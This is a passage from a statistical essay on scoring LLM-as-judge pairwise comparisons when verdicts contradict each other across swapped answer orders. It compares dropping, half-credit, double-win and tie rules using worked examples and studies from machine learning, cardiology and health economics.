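| 1 | 67% | 56.0% | 68.2% |

When the threshold is above zero, neither rate matches the true win rate of 59.9%. Dropping inconsistent verdicts overstates it by 4.0 points at a threshold of 0.5 and by 8.3 points at a threshold of 1. Giving them half credit understates it by 1.1 and 3.8 points at the same thresholds.

This happens because q is only slightly above one half. A is the better model overall, so it is also better on slightly more than half of the close pairs. Among the inconsistent pairs, it is better on 53.1% at a threshold of 0.5 and 55.7% at a threshold of 1. Half credit treats these pairs as an even split, which is nearly right, while dropping them is equivalent to assuming that A won 63.9% or 68.2% of them. When contradictions come mainly from close pairs, half credit will usually be closer to the true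 win rate, though it will slightly understate the better model's lead.

### What each rate estimates

The three rates answer different questions, and an evaluator who reports one should say which:

- The half-credit rate estimates how often this judge would pick A on a prompt of this kind, with the order chosen by coin toss.
- The consistent-only rate estimates how often A wins among the prompts on which this judge names the same winner twice. That set of prompts changes with the judge, the prompt layout and the opponent.
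- The double-win rate estimates how often A wins in both orders, out of all prompts.

All of them need a further assumption about the judge's errors and about q to estimate how often A's answer is better. People could label a sample of the inconsistent pairs to measure q, which takes much less work than labelling the whole test set.

### The leader can change

Evaluators often compare many models with one baseline and rank them by win rate. Suppose they compare each of two models, X and Y, with the baseline on 100 prompts.

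| Model | W | L | I | Half-credit rate | Consistent-only rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60% | 75% |
| Y | 60 | 30 | 10 | 65% | 66.7% |

Y leads by 5 points under half credit, but X leads by 8.3 points when the evaluator drops inconsistent verdicts. Dropping them multiplies X's lead over the baseline by 2.5 and Y's by 1.11. With these inconsistency shares, X leads after the drop whenever its half-credit rate is above 56.7%.

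Differences in f this large could easily arise in practice. If X is a lightly tuned version of the baseline, its answers will often resemble the baseline's, and judges in SAGE gave inconsistent verdicts far more often when comparing answers from a single model. X would then get a large multiplier because its answers are similar to the baseline's.

That does not prove that Y is better. X is better than the baseline on 30 prompts plus some share of its 60 inconsistent ones, and Y on 60 plus some share of its 10. If Y is better on five of those 10, X must be better on more than 35 of its 60, or about 58%, to be ahead. Ranking X first requires evidence that it does that well on its inconsistent prompts. Using the consistent-only rate means assuming, without any evidence, that X is better on 75% of them.

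Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the consistent verdicts does not help, because it uses the same counts. Dropping the inconsistent verdicts gives X a score of ln(30/10) = 1.10 relative to the baseline, while counting each as half a win gives ln(60/40) = 0.41. Y's score barely changes, from 0.69 to 0.62.

The example also shows why readers need f for each comparison and not just for the whole benchmark. The average inconsistency share for X and Y is 35%. Correcting X's 75% with this average gives 66.3%, which would wrongly put X above Y's 65%.

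### With ties, even two models can swap places

If the judge may answer "tie", dropping inconsistent pairs can change which of two models leads. Suppose that, of 100 pairs, A wins 5 in both orders and loses 6 in both orders. On another 30, A wins in one order and ties in the other. On the remaining 59, the judge picks A in one order and B in the other.

Averaging all 200 calls, with a tie as half a win, gives A (5 + 30 × ¾ + 59 × ½)/100 = 57%. Keeping only the pairs with the same winner twice gives 5/11 = 45.5%. (Turning every other pair into a tie worth half a win gives 49.5%, so A is behind under that rule as well.)

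Each win-plus-tie pair moves the average half as much as a consistent win. Dropping these pairs therefore changes the leader when they favor the model with fewer consistent wins by more than twice the difference between W and L. In the example, they favor that model by 30 pairs, and the difference between W and L is 1.

The effect will usually be much smaller in real cases. GPT-5-mini gave a win plus a tie on 26.4% of the summary pairs with the article first. If 60% of those leaned one way and 40% the other, the surplus would be 5.3% of all pairs. Dropping these win-plus-tie pairs could change the leader only if W and L differed by less than 2.6% of all pairs. Dropping them is therefore risky mainly in close contests, which are also where people most want to know who won.

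Allowing ties can also make a judge more consistent but cause dropped verdicts to exaggerate a lead more. Zarei and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge each quality separately, with the article last. Letting it answer "Equal" and write notes first cut disagreement between the two orders from 82.2% to 36.4%. But most of the agreement consisted of "Equal" answers, and the share of cases in which GPT-4o-mini named the same winner twice fell from 17.8% to 8.9%. Keeping only those cases would multiply a lead by 11.2, compared with 5.6 before the change. A model with a half-credit rate of 52% would then score about 72%.

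### What happened when people's verdicts went through a similar filter

*AVC-Reward* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports human verdicts before and after such a selection. The researchers trained a model to score how well the sound in a generated video matches the picture, and used it to tune a video generator called LTX-2. For each of 100 prompts from three benchmarks, three people compared the tuned generator's video with those from the original LTX-2 and from OmniNFT, another tuned version. Each person chose the best video, or the best two if these were hard to separate.

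Wu and colleagues then recalculated the results using only prompts on which all three people made the same choice. This filter also selects cases by their verdicts, but it requires agreement between people instead of between two orders. The table shows the new generator's win rates.

| Opponent | Question | All verdicts, by benchmark | Unanimous prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNFT | Match of sound and picture | 63.5–73.1% | 90.0% |
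| LTX-2 | Match of sound and picture | 65.5–72.3% | 72.7% |
| OmniNFT | Overall quality | 57.7–72.2% | 75.0% |
| LTX-2 | Overall quality | 64.5–70.0% | 69.2% |

The filter also reversed the ranking of the two older generators. On overall quality, people chose OmniNFT more often than LTX-2 in all three benchmarks, but on the unanimous prompts, LTX-2 received 25.0% of the choices and OmniNFT 18.8%.

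Noisy voting could produce the whole increase to 90.0% among unanimous votes. If three people vote independently and each prefers one side with the same probability, keeping only unanimous votes cubes the odds. Wu and colleagues' generator beat OmniNFT on sound about 68% of the time over the three benchmarks, and cubing those odds gives roughly 91%. They interpreted the unanimous results as a sign that their generator's advantage becomes clearer when people agree.

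However, the same calculation fails for LTX-2. The win rate of about 70% should have risen to 93% but reached only 72.7%. Perhaps the original LTX-2 was plainly better on some prompts, so people agreed in its favor on those and against it on others.

These figures show how unevenly this kind of filter can move results, but the sample is too small to give more than weak evidence about which generator is better. Wu and colleagues do not give the size of the unanimous subset, but the percentages for sound fit nine, one and four choices out of 14, which would mean as few as 13 prompts. In that case, 90% would fall to 80% if one prompt went the other way.

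### Dropping is standard when testing for a difference

Leaving out undecided pairs is an established practice. The sign test, a very old method for paired data, counts the pairs that favour each side, ignores ties, and checks whether the split is more lopsided than coin tosses would produce.

McNemar's test does the same for two yes-or-no measurements on the same subjects. The usual versions use only the discordant pairs, those where the two measurements differ (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*).

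To apply it to a judge, record for each call whether the judge picked the answer shown first. On a pair that A wins in both orders, the record is "yes" when A comes first and "no" when A comes second. On a pair that A loses in both orders, it is the other way round. An inconsistent verdict gives the same record twice. So the discordant pairs are W and L, and the test statistic is

z = (W − L)/√(W + L).

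The formula for z does not include the number of inconsistent verdicts. With W = 30 and L = 10, z is 3.16, and if the judge had no preference between the models, a split at least that uneven would occur about twice in a thousand tries. The test is valid for checking whether the half-credit rate differs from 50%, because that rate is 50% exactly when W equals L. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the judge prefers one model can therefore leave out the inconsistent pairs.

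There can be good evidence of a preference even when the preference is tiny. With W = 30, L = 10 and 9,960 inconsistent verdicts, z is still 3.16 and the consistent-only rate is still 75%, but the half-credit rate is 50.1%.

Medical researchers routinely separate the significance test from the size of the effect. Fagerland and colleagues give an example of 161 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, before and after a course of follow-up treatment. Sixteen patients gained a complete response, 6 lost one, and 139 stayed as they were. The test uses only the 22 who changed and gives a p-value of 0.033. The effect is measured over all 161 patients, as a rise in complete responses from 40% to 47%. Sixteen out of 22 is 73%, but that is not the share of patients who benefited.

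When few consistent pairs remain, the version of the test also matters. For the myeloma data, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.053, which moves the result above the usual 5% threshold. Fagerland and colleagues found the exact version too cautious and recommend the "mid-p" version, whose false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they tried.

Leaving ties out of the test is not the only option. *A trinomial test for paired data when there are many ties* (2011) presents a test that keeps them, and in simulations it detected real differences more often than the sign test did. Market researchers have the same problem with people who taste two products and have no preference. Quirk's, a trade magazine, gives a formula for the variance of the difference between the two shares that keeps those people in the sample:

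[P_A + P_B − (P_A − P_B)²]/(n − 1).

For the judge with 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 inconsistent verdicts, the half-credit rate is 60%, give or take 6 points (a 95% interval). The consistent-only rate is based on 40 pairs and is 75%, give or take 13 points. Dropping the inconsistent verdicts increases both the lead over 50% and the margin of error, so the evidence is about as strong as before. A reader who sees "75%" without the margin will think the evidence is stronger.

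### The same argument in cardiology

Cardiologists have argued about how to handle ties since they adopted a measure called the win ratio. They compare every patient who received a treatment with every patient who did not, record which of the two fared better, and divide wins by losses, ignoring ties. A rival measure, the win odds, counts each tie as half a win and half a loss before dividing. In the notation used here, the win ratio is W/L and the win odds are (W + I/2)/(L + I/2).

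*Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* (Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra, 2023) argues that the win ratio overstates a treatment's effect because it ignores ties. In TRILUMINATE, a trial of a heart-valve repair, there were 11,348 wins, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties. The win ratio was 1.48 and the win odds, which include ties, were 1.28. These correspond to win rates of 59.8% and 56.0%. In PARADISE-MI, a drug trial in which about 71% of comparisons were ties, the win ratio was 1.17 and the win odds were 1.05.

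Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024) defend the win ratio in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, interpreting it as the odds of a win in a pair that is not tied. They recommend reporting it with the win difference, which is wins minus losses as a percentage of all pairs. They advise against the win odds, which they think lack insight. The choice between win ratio and win odds makes little difference when there are few ties. In PARTNER, a trial of a replacement heart valve with 11.7% ties, the win rate is 65% if ties are dropped and 63% if they are split evenly between wins and losses.

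The two camps disagree less than they appear to. The win difference is (W − L)/N, twice the half-credit lead, and *Predicting Win‐Loss Probabilities for Composite Time‐to‐Event Outcomes* gives the formula for converting it to the win odds, (1 + difference)/(1 − difference). Both camps want readers to have a figure that covers every pair. For LLM judges, that would mean reporting f or the half-credit rate alongside any consistent-only rate.

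A tie between two patients usually means that neither fared better during the trial, so splitting it evenly is natural. The comparison with inconsistent verdicts is limited, because one answer may be clearly better even though the judge failed to pick a winner.

Brocai and Becker give another reason for dropping inconsistent verdicts, arguing that the comparisons that cause most of the inconsistency often matter least for recovering a ranking. This is plausible when each model meets many opponents, because the clear wins and losses largely determine the order. It is less convincing when every model meets a single baseline, as X and Y did, and it does not justify dropping verdicts for anyone who reports the win rate itself.

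### Deleting "irrational" answers

Health economists had a similar dispute over discarding people's answers. In a choice experiment, people choose between options, such as medical tests that differ in cost and accuracy, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters. Some researchers deleted answers that looked irrational, such as when someone passed over an option that offered more of a good thing.

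Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting ‘irrational’ responses from discrete choice experiments*, warned that deleting such responses could remove valid preferences, cause selection bias and make the estimates less precise. Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, had people think aloud as they chose. Some participants assumed that a more expensive test would be better, so choosing it made sense to them.

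An LLM judge's contradictory verdicts can still contain usable information. Zarei and colleagues had their judges rate each preference from 1 (slight) to 3 (decisive). If a judge decisively prefers summary A in one order and slightly prefers summary B in the other, A comes out two points ahead. They combined the ratings into one net verdict per pair when they measured how far the judges agreed with one another. Dropping the pair or giving each side half a win discards that information. The study had no human ratings to check the net verdicts against, so nobody has yet shown that they pick the better summary.

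## What happens when only wins in both orders count, or inconsistent verdicts become ties?

Both rules avoid the selection bias that comes from dropping pairs. However, counting only wins in both orders gives every model a lower win rate than it would get if inconsistent verdicts counted as half a win, and the drop is largest for models with many inconsistent verdicts. Counting inconsistent verdicts as ties keeps equal models at 50%, but it makes unequal models look closer than they are if the judge has a strong position bias.

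### Equal models no longer score 50%

The double-win rates of two models, W/N and L/N, add up to 1 − f rather than 1. Two equally good models therefore score (1 − f)/2 each. With f = 0.4, each scores 30%, and a reader who expects equally good models to score 50% will think both are losing.

When only wins in both orders count, the score that two equal models would get also depends on the judge. With the shares of inconsistent verdicts that Zarei and colleagues measured on newspaper summaries, two equal summarizers would score 23.4% each with DeepSeek-V3.1 (article first) and 38.2% each with GPT-OSS-120b (article last). A score of 30% would therefore put a model ahead with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge but behind with GPT-OSS-120b.

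More position bias lowers the double-win rate even if the answers stay the same. For the noisy judge from the previous section, which would pick A 60% of the time if position played no role, A's double-win rate is 36% when the position bonus b is 0, 29% when b is 1 and 15% when b is 2.

The double-win rate makes more sense for a judge with a fixed bonus and no randomness. Such a judge picks A in both orders only when A's lead in quality exceeds the bonus, so the rate is the share of prompts on which A is better by more than the bonus. In the earlier example, where A was better on 59.9% of prompts, its double-win rate is 40.1% with a bonus of 0.5 and 22.7% with a bonus of 1. A company that would have to pay a lot to switch models might want to know how often the new one is clearly better, but the threshold for "clearly better" here comes from the judge's position bias rather than from anyone's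 choice.

### A model that rarely loses can rank lower

Suppose an evaluator compares models X and Y with the same baseline on 100 prompts each.

| Model | W | L | I | Double-win rate | Half-credit rate | Consistent-only rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 5 | 55 | 40% | 67.5% | 88.9% |
| Y | 55 | 40 | 5 | 55% | 57.5% | 57.9% |

Y leads by 15 points if only wins in both orders count. X leads by 10 points if inconsistent verdicts get half credit, and by 31 if the evaluator drops them. The rate of wins in both orders always equals the half-credit rate minus f/2, where f is the share of inconsistent verdicts, so counting only those wins lowers X's score by 27.5 points and Y's by 2.5.

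Y has the higher double-win rate because that rate counts inconsistent verdicts as losses. Y lost 40 prompts in both orders and X lost five, but the formula uses neither number. If retraining turns 30 of a model's clear losses into inconsistent verdicts, its double-win rate doesn't change, while its half-credit rate rises by 15 points.

X may still be the worse model, but if Y is better on half of its five inconsistent prompts, X would have to be better on fewer than about 32% of its 55 inconsistent prompts. An evaluator who prefers the double-win rate can report the double-loss rate with it. Given "40% won, 5% lost" for X and "55% won, 40% lost" for Y, a reader can also work out the share of inconsistent verdicts.

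### A study that published both rates

In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues computed win rates both ways on the same votes. They built eight AI systems that imitate US Supreme Court justices' questions so that lawyers can practise. Law students and graduate researchers compared the systems' questions with each other and with the justices' actual questions. For each pair, they chose the more realistic question, called a tie or marked both as bad.

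Each system took part in 152 comparisons. The "strict" rate counts only wins, and the "weighted" rate counts a tie as half a win. The arithmetic is the same for these human votes as for an LLM judge's verdicts in two orders. Disagreement between annotators about the winner also counted as a tie, so the ties are a fair analogue of inconsistent verdicts.

| Source of the questions | Ties, share of all pairs | Strict | Weighted |
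|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, with search tools | 16% | 47.4% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22% | 43.4% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 40.8% | 51.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, prompt only | 17% | 40.8% | 49.3% |
| The real justices | 22% | 30.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, with search tools | 11% | 15.8% | 21.4% |

Zhang and colleagues called the differences between the strict and weighted rates small and reported only the weighted rates in their main text. They were right about the ranking of the nine sources, where the only change was that GPT-4o and the prompted Gemini tied. But the rates themselves changed by 6 to 11 points, and no source reached 50% on the strict measure, though three did on the weighted one.

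The order stayed the same because the sources had similar shares of ties. Two sources can swap places only if half the difference between their tie shares is larger than the gap between their weighted rates. Tie shares ranged from 11% to 22%, so the switch could change the gap between two sources by at most 5.6 points, while the weighted rates spanned 34 points. GPT-4o and Gemini came closest to swapping. GPT-4o led by 1.6 points, and its five extra ties were worth exactly 1.6 points.

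LLM-judge comparisons won't always be this well behaved, because inconsistency shares can differ much more between models. An evaluator can check this before choosing a rule, since the calculation needs only each model's inconsistency share, f.

Even the nine weighted rates in this study average 42.4% rather than 50%, because pairs with two bad questions stayed in the denominator but gave neither side any credit. The real justices, at 41.1%, were close to that average. Counting those pairs as half a win for each side too would have put the prompted Gemini ahead of GPT-4o, 56.9% to 55.3%.

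### Half credit cancels the direction of position bias

Counting an inconsistent verdict as half a win for each model avoids this problem, provided every pair is included. If the judge must pick a winner each time, model A's score is the average of its win rates in the two orders, so equal models each score 50% regardless of the judge's position bias.

If the judge picks the first answer both times on F of the N pairs and the second both times on S of them, A's win rates in the two orders differ by (F − S)/N. For DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first, that difference was 51 points. Averaging the two orders removes all of it, but both models still get the same credit on every pair where position decided the verdict. The more such pairs, the closer both models' average win rates are to 50%.

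### How much sensitivity averaging loses

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, a paper that also proposes a statistical correction, work out the size of this effect for the same kind of noisy judge. They write its log-odds of picking an answer, leaving position aside, as γx, where x is the answer's advantage in quality and γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality. With a bonus of β for the first position, averaging the two orders gives

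m(x) = ½[σ(γx + β) + σ(γx − β)].

For equally good answers, x is 0 and m is one half, so the bias no longer favors either answer. It still flattens the curve. Near x = 0, the log-odds of m rise with quality at a rate of γ(1 − D²) instead of γ, where D is the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the probability that it picks the second.

The factor comes from the shape of the logistic curve. When a judge picks an answer with probability p, a small improvement in the answer changes p in proportion to p(1 − p). An unbiased judge facing two equal answers has p = 0.5, so p(1 − p) is 0.25. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has p = 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, so p(1 − p) is 0.09 in both. The biased judge therefore has 0.09/0.25 = 36% of the unbiased judge's sensitivity. The formula gives the same result, since D is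 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and 1 − 0.8² is 0.36.

The last column of the table shows the half-credit rate for an answer that the judge would pick 60% of the time without position bias.

| How often the judge picks the first of two equal answers | Sensitivity kept | A true 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 60.0% |
| 60% | 96% | 59.6% |
| 70% | 84% | 58.5% |
| 80% | 64% | 56.5% |
| 90% | 36% | 53.7% |
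| 99% | 4% | 50.4% |

Mild position bias removes almost no information about quality from the judge's verdicts, while severe bias removes nearly all of it. The loss is the same whether the judge favours the first or the second position. Collecting more data does not reduce it, because the formula already describes the average over infinitely many verdicts.

Averaging shrinks large differences in quality proportionally less than small ones. If the judge would pick an answer 99% of the time without position bias, the answer's half-credit rate with the 90% judge is 95.8%, which preserves about two thirds of its lead in log-odds. Averaging does not reverse close contests in this model, because m(x) is above one half whenever x is above zero.

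The other rules do no better with the 90% judge. If the judge's two calls are independent, an answer with a true rate of 60% has a double-win rate of 13.3%, and its consistent-only rate is still 69.2%. Averaging is also better than leaving the order unbalanced. With β = 1 and the better answer first in only 40% of comparisons, Liu and colleagues calculate that a fit without a position term recovers about 53% of the judge's sensitivity. With balanced orders and nearly equal answers, the formula gives 79%.

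### The test on real judges

The derivation assumes that position adds the same amount to the log-odds of every comparison, which may not hold for real judges. Liu and colleagues tested it on judgments by 18 LLM judges on 990 questions. They used 594 of the questions to estimate each judge's position bonus and a quality score for each model. They then kept the quality scores fixed and used 198 other questions to estimate each judge's sensitivity twice, once ignoring position and once allowing for the bonus they had already estimated.

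If the formula is right, the ratio of the two sensitivities should equal 1 − D². For the 15 judges with a usable ratio, the correlation between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios was 0.99. The observed ratios were on average 1.03 times the predicted ones, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.08. Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity was 0.36 when the fit ignored position and 0.67 when the fit accounted for it.

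This is good evidence that the logistic model describes these judges well enough for the formula to be useful. It can't show that 0.67 is Llama-4-Scout's true sensitivity, because nobody knows the true value. The test also doesn't cover the most extreme judges. Three were excluded because one or both of their estimated sensitivities were zero, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, picked the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs.

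Liu and colleagues also averaged the two orders, as the half-credit rule does. The median judge kept 93% of its position-adjusted sensitivity, which is about what the formula predicts for a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 63% of the time. Gemma-3n-E4B kept 71% and Llama-4-Scout 54%. Half credit therefore loses little sensitivity for most of these judges. An evaluator can tell whether this holds for their own judge from the number of inconsistent verdicts and how evenly those verdicts split between the two positions.

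### A tie may not mean that the answers are equal

Reports usually record half credit as a "tie", which readers will take to mean that the answers were about equally good. A judge's instructions can also cause it to produce ties. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) built a benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, to measure this.

LLM judges often prefer an answer that displays sources and citation marks, even if these add nothing, and evaluators respond by telling the judge to ignore them. Starting from this bias, Zhao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of answers to questions that require combining several facts. Both answers in a pair reach the same correct conclusion, but the plain one gives every step needed to support it, while the one with citations leaves out or weakens a step. Two people compared the answers without knowing which was supposed to win, and both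 preferred the plain answer on 91 of the 100 pairs.

Five judges then compared the pairs in both orders, with prompts of increasing strictness. The table gives the share of verdicts that were ties.

| Judge | "Choose the better answer" | "Ignore citation formatting" | "Correctness first" | "Tie if both are correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 9% | 28.5% | 89% |
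| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.5% | 17% | 21% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 10% | 8% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 3% | 57% | 48% |

The last column was a deliberate stress test. Its prompt told the judge to call a tie whenever both final answers were correct, so the many ties show only that the judges mostly followed the instruction. The "correctness first" column is more worrying. Its prompt explicitly allowed the judge to use complete support as a tiebreaker, but three of the five judges still called ties in more than a fifth of their verdicts. Claude called ties on 42 of the 100 pairs, and people had called a tie on only five of those 42.

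On another 100 pairs, the plain answer was only slightly more specific, and people mostly called ties. The three commercial judges also called ties on about 99% of these pairs under the "correctness first" prompt. A tie from the same judge and prompt can therefore be right on one set of pairs and wrong on another.

The win rate depends on how these ties are counted. Under "correctness first", Claude picked the plain answer in 71.5% of its verdicts and never picked the weaker one. Counting each tie as half a win gives the plain answers a win rate of 85.8%, compared with 95.5% from the human votes. Dropping the ties gives 100%, which is closer. Half credit falls short here because the plain answer was better in nearly all the tied pairs, as Zhao and colleagues had designed them. A real comparison between two models will rarely be that one-sided, but it could come close if one model has a consistent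 weakness that the judge misses because of its instructions.

Much milder wording would have been enough. On the pairs with slight differences, GPT-5.5 originally picked the answer with citations in 50.5% of verdicts. A warning not to prefer an answer merely because it looks sourced cut the rate of such picks to zero for all three commercial judges. On the pairs with a real gap, the warning produced ties in at most 3% of their verdicts.

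Zhao and colleagues also split the work into two calls. The first rewrote each answer as a list of facts, reasoning links and missing support, without the citations, and the second compared the lists. The five judges then picked the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of verdicts. This cost more than five times as much as a single call. Because the first call already lists missing support, it may be doing part of the judging.

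### The same pairs can give 33% ties or 13%

The judges in TraceJudgeBench declared ties themselves. Soumik (2026), in a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, shows that counting contradictory verdicts as ties is just as sensitive to the prompt. Soumik had five judges compare 400 pairs of MT-Bench answers under this rule.

With a minimal prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's judgments produced ties on 32.8% of the pairs. With a prompt that made it reason step by step and score five criteria, they produced ties on 12.5%. The answers being compared were identical, so at least 20 percentage points of the original ties came from Soumik's minimal prompt. Agreement with human votes rose from 58.8% to 69.5%, which suggests that many of the new decisions were correct. If only wins in both orders counted, two equally good models would each win 33.6% of the pairs under the first prompt and 43.8% under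 the second.

Converting contradictory verdicts into ties lowered all five judges' agreement with the correct labels on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other has some superficial appeal. GPT-4o's agreement fell to 62.3%, from 73.4% when Soumik asked it once with the same minimal prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to 76.0% from 83.5%.

Most of the drop in accuracy comes from the scoring rule. LLMBar has no tied labels, so every tie counts as an error. When a judge picks a different answer in each order, exactly one of its two verdicts is correct, and a single call would have been right on about half of those pairs. If f is the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts, scoring them all as wrong lowers accuracy by f/2, the same penalty as under the double-win rule. The judges had not become worse at telling good answers from bad ones, so giving half a point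 for each tie would largely restore the original figures.

Testing a judge on identical answers does not show how often it will produce these ties. When Soumik gave the judges two copies of the same answer, their net preference for either position was at most 4 points. In a similar check, Zhao and colleagues got a tie every time from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek. Two copies of one text are easy to recognise as equal, but the contradictions appear when the answers differ and the judge has to decide whether the difference matters.

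### Letting the judge say "Equal"

An evaluator could let the judge declare a tie instead of inferring one from inconsistent verdicts. Zarei and colleagues tested this on their newspaper summaries. When the judges gave one overall preference, adding an "Equal" option increased total disagreement between the orders in six of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout.

They then asked for separate verdicts on factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, and tried two changes, the "Equal" option and reflection. In reflection, the judge writes notes on each summary by itself before comparing them, and the same notes are used for both orders. For prompts with the article last, the table shows how often the verdicts from the two orders disagreed and how often the judge named the same winner in both.

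| Judge | Disagreement, neither change | "Equal" only | Reflection only | Both | Same winner twice, neither | Same winner twice, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.2% | 61.1% | 63.2% | 36.4% | 17.8% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.9% | 52.8% | 34.5% | 27.8% | 50.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 34.1% | 21.8% | 39.2% | 12.1% | 65.9% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 37.5% | 48.0% | 30.9% | 13.0% | 62.5% | 29.2% |

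Either change alone could backfire. Together they cut disagreement by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations of judge and layout, the largest and most consistent improvement Zarei and colleagues found.

However, the share of verdicts with the same winner in both orders also fell in all eight combinations, because the judges answered "Equal" twice on 51% to 67% of comparisons. Two equal summarizers would each win in both orders on only 4% to 15% of comparisons, so a real difference between summarizers would have to show up in a small part of the data.

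Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on whether the summaries judged "Equal" twice really were equal, which is unknown without human ratings. In the tests with one overall preference, Zarei and colleagues found that pairs judged "Equal" in both orders were noticeably more alike than pairs on which the judge named a winner both times. The difference in text similarity was 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 between flipped and consistent pairs under forced choice. Similar wording is weak evidence of equal quality, but it suggests that two "Equal" verdicts carry information that a contradiction does not, and an evaluator who counts both as ties loses that information.

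## Does leaving out inconsistent verdicts make the judge look more accurate?

Yes, as long as the judge does better than chance. Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, so they too must decide what to do when it contradicts itself. Suppose people prefer one answer in every pair and the judge must pick a winner. It is right in both orders on a share c of the pairs, wrong in both on a share w, and inconsistent on a share f. Its accuracy can then be any of three figures:

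- c/(c + w), the consistent-only accuracy, which leaves out inconsistent verdicts;
- c + f/2, the average accuracy of a single call;
- c, the both-orders accuracy, which treats every inconsistent verdict as an error.

These correspond to the consistent-only, half-credit and double-win rates, so leaving out inconsistent verdicts again exaggerates any lead over 50%. A judge that chose at random on every call would score 50% on the first two and 25% on the third.

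### GPT-4's agreement with people

The best-known figure for an LLM judge, that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, leaves out ties and inconsistent verdicts. It counts only the votes on which both the judge and the person named a winner. Zheng and colleagues also published a figure that keeps every vote and treats inconsistent verdicts as ties, so the judge and the person agree if they name the same winner or both call a tie. The MT-Bench rows below cover the first question of each conversation, and the Chatbot Arena rows cover votes by visitors to a public website.

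| Who is compared with a human voter | Agreement, all votes | Agreement, both named a winner | Votes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench: GPT-4, comparing pairs | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 | 64% |
| MT-Bench: GPT-4, grading each answer alone | 60% of 1,280 | 85% of 739 | 58% |
| MT-Bench: Claude | 54% of 1,341 | 85% of 648 | 48% |
| MT-Bench: another person | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 | 66% |
| Chatbot Arena: GPT-4, comparing pairs | 64% of 3,066 | 87% of 1,944 | 63% |
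| Chatbot Arena: GPT-3.5 | 54% of 3,061 | 83% of 1,567 | 51% |
| Chatbot Arena: Claude | 53% of 3,062 | 84% of 1,475 | 48% |

Leaving out inconsistent verdicts cannot explain the whole rise, because the second version also drops every pair that the person or the judge called a tie. Two random voters agree 33% of the time with three possible verdicts and 50% with two, so even random votes would gain 17 points. Agreement between people rose by 18 points, almost as much as GPT-4's 19. The clearest evidence is the row where GPT-4 graded each answer alone, because agreement rose by 25 points even though there was no order to swap and so no inconsistent verdicts.

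Subtracting 17 points to correct for chance would also be wrong, because chance matters less for a judge that is usually right. On a scale where 0 is random agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4's pairwise score on MT-Bench still rises from 0.49 to 0.70, so the remaining votes are easier to agree on even after allowing for chance.

Counting only the votes where both the judge and the person named a winner hides most of the difference between judges. On Chatbot Arena, the three judges that compared pairs agree with people on 53% to 64% of all votes, but on 83% to 87% of these decisive votes. Claude's 84% is close to GPT-4's 87% but comes from far fewer votes. GPT-4 named the same winner as the person on 55% of all votes, and Claude on about 40%. Zheng and colleagues pointed this out, and attributed GPT-4's larger number of decisive votes partly to its weaker position bias.

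Even the 85% is an average over easy and hard comparisons. Among votes where both GPT-4 and the person named a winner, agreement rose from 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very different ones. Someone using GPT-4 to compare two closely matched models should expect agreement closer to 70%.

GPT-4 can agree with people more often (85%) than people agree with each other (81%) without being a better judge than a person. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees (33%), but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people (67%). Zheng and colleagues therefore also compared votes with the human majority. When both the vote and the majority named a winner, individual people agreed with the majority 90% of the time and GPT-4 did 85% of the time.

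### A test without human ties

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of inconsistent verdicts. Four small open models had to choose which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. People had already put the two passages in different relevance classes, so every pair had a right answer. The table gives the results for one of the two test collections. The last column adds half the inconsistent share to the share that was right in both orders.

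| Judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Inconsistent | Consistent-only accuracy | Single-call accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 50.6% | 4.0% | 45.4% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.4% | 5.9% | 43.7% | 89.5% | 72.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 7.9% | 35.6% | 87.8% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.6% | 10.4% | 32.0% | 84.7% | 73.6% |

Qwen is the best judge and Llama the worst if inconsistent verdicts are left out, but Llama is the best if judges get credit only for pairs they judge correctly in both orders. The four judges' accuracies on a single call are within about two points of each other. Qwen's 8-point lead over Llama in consistent-only accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which model is more likely to be right on the next pair.

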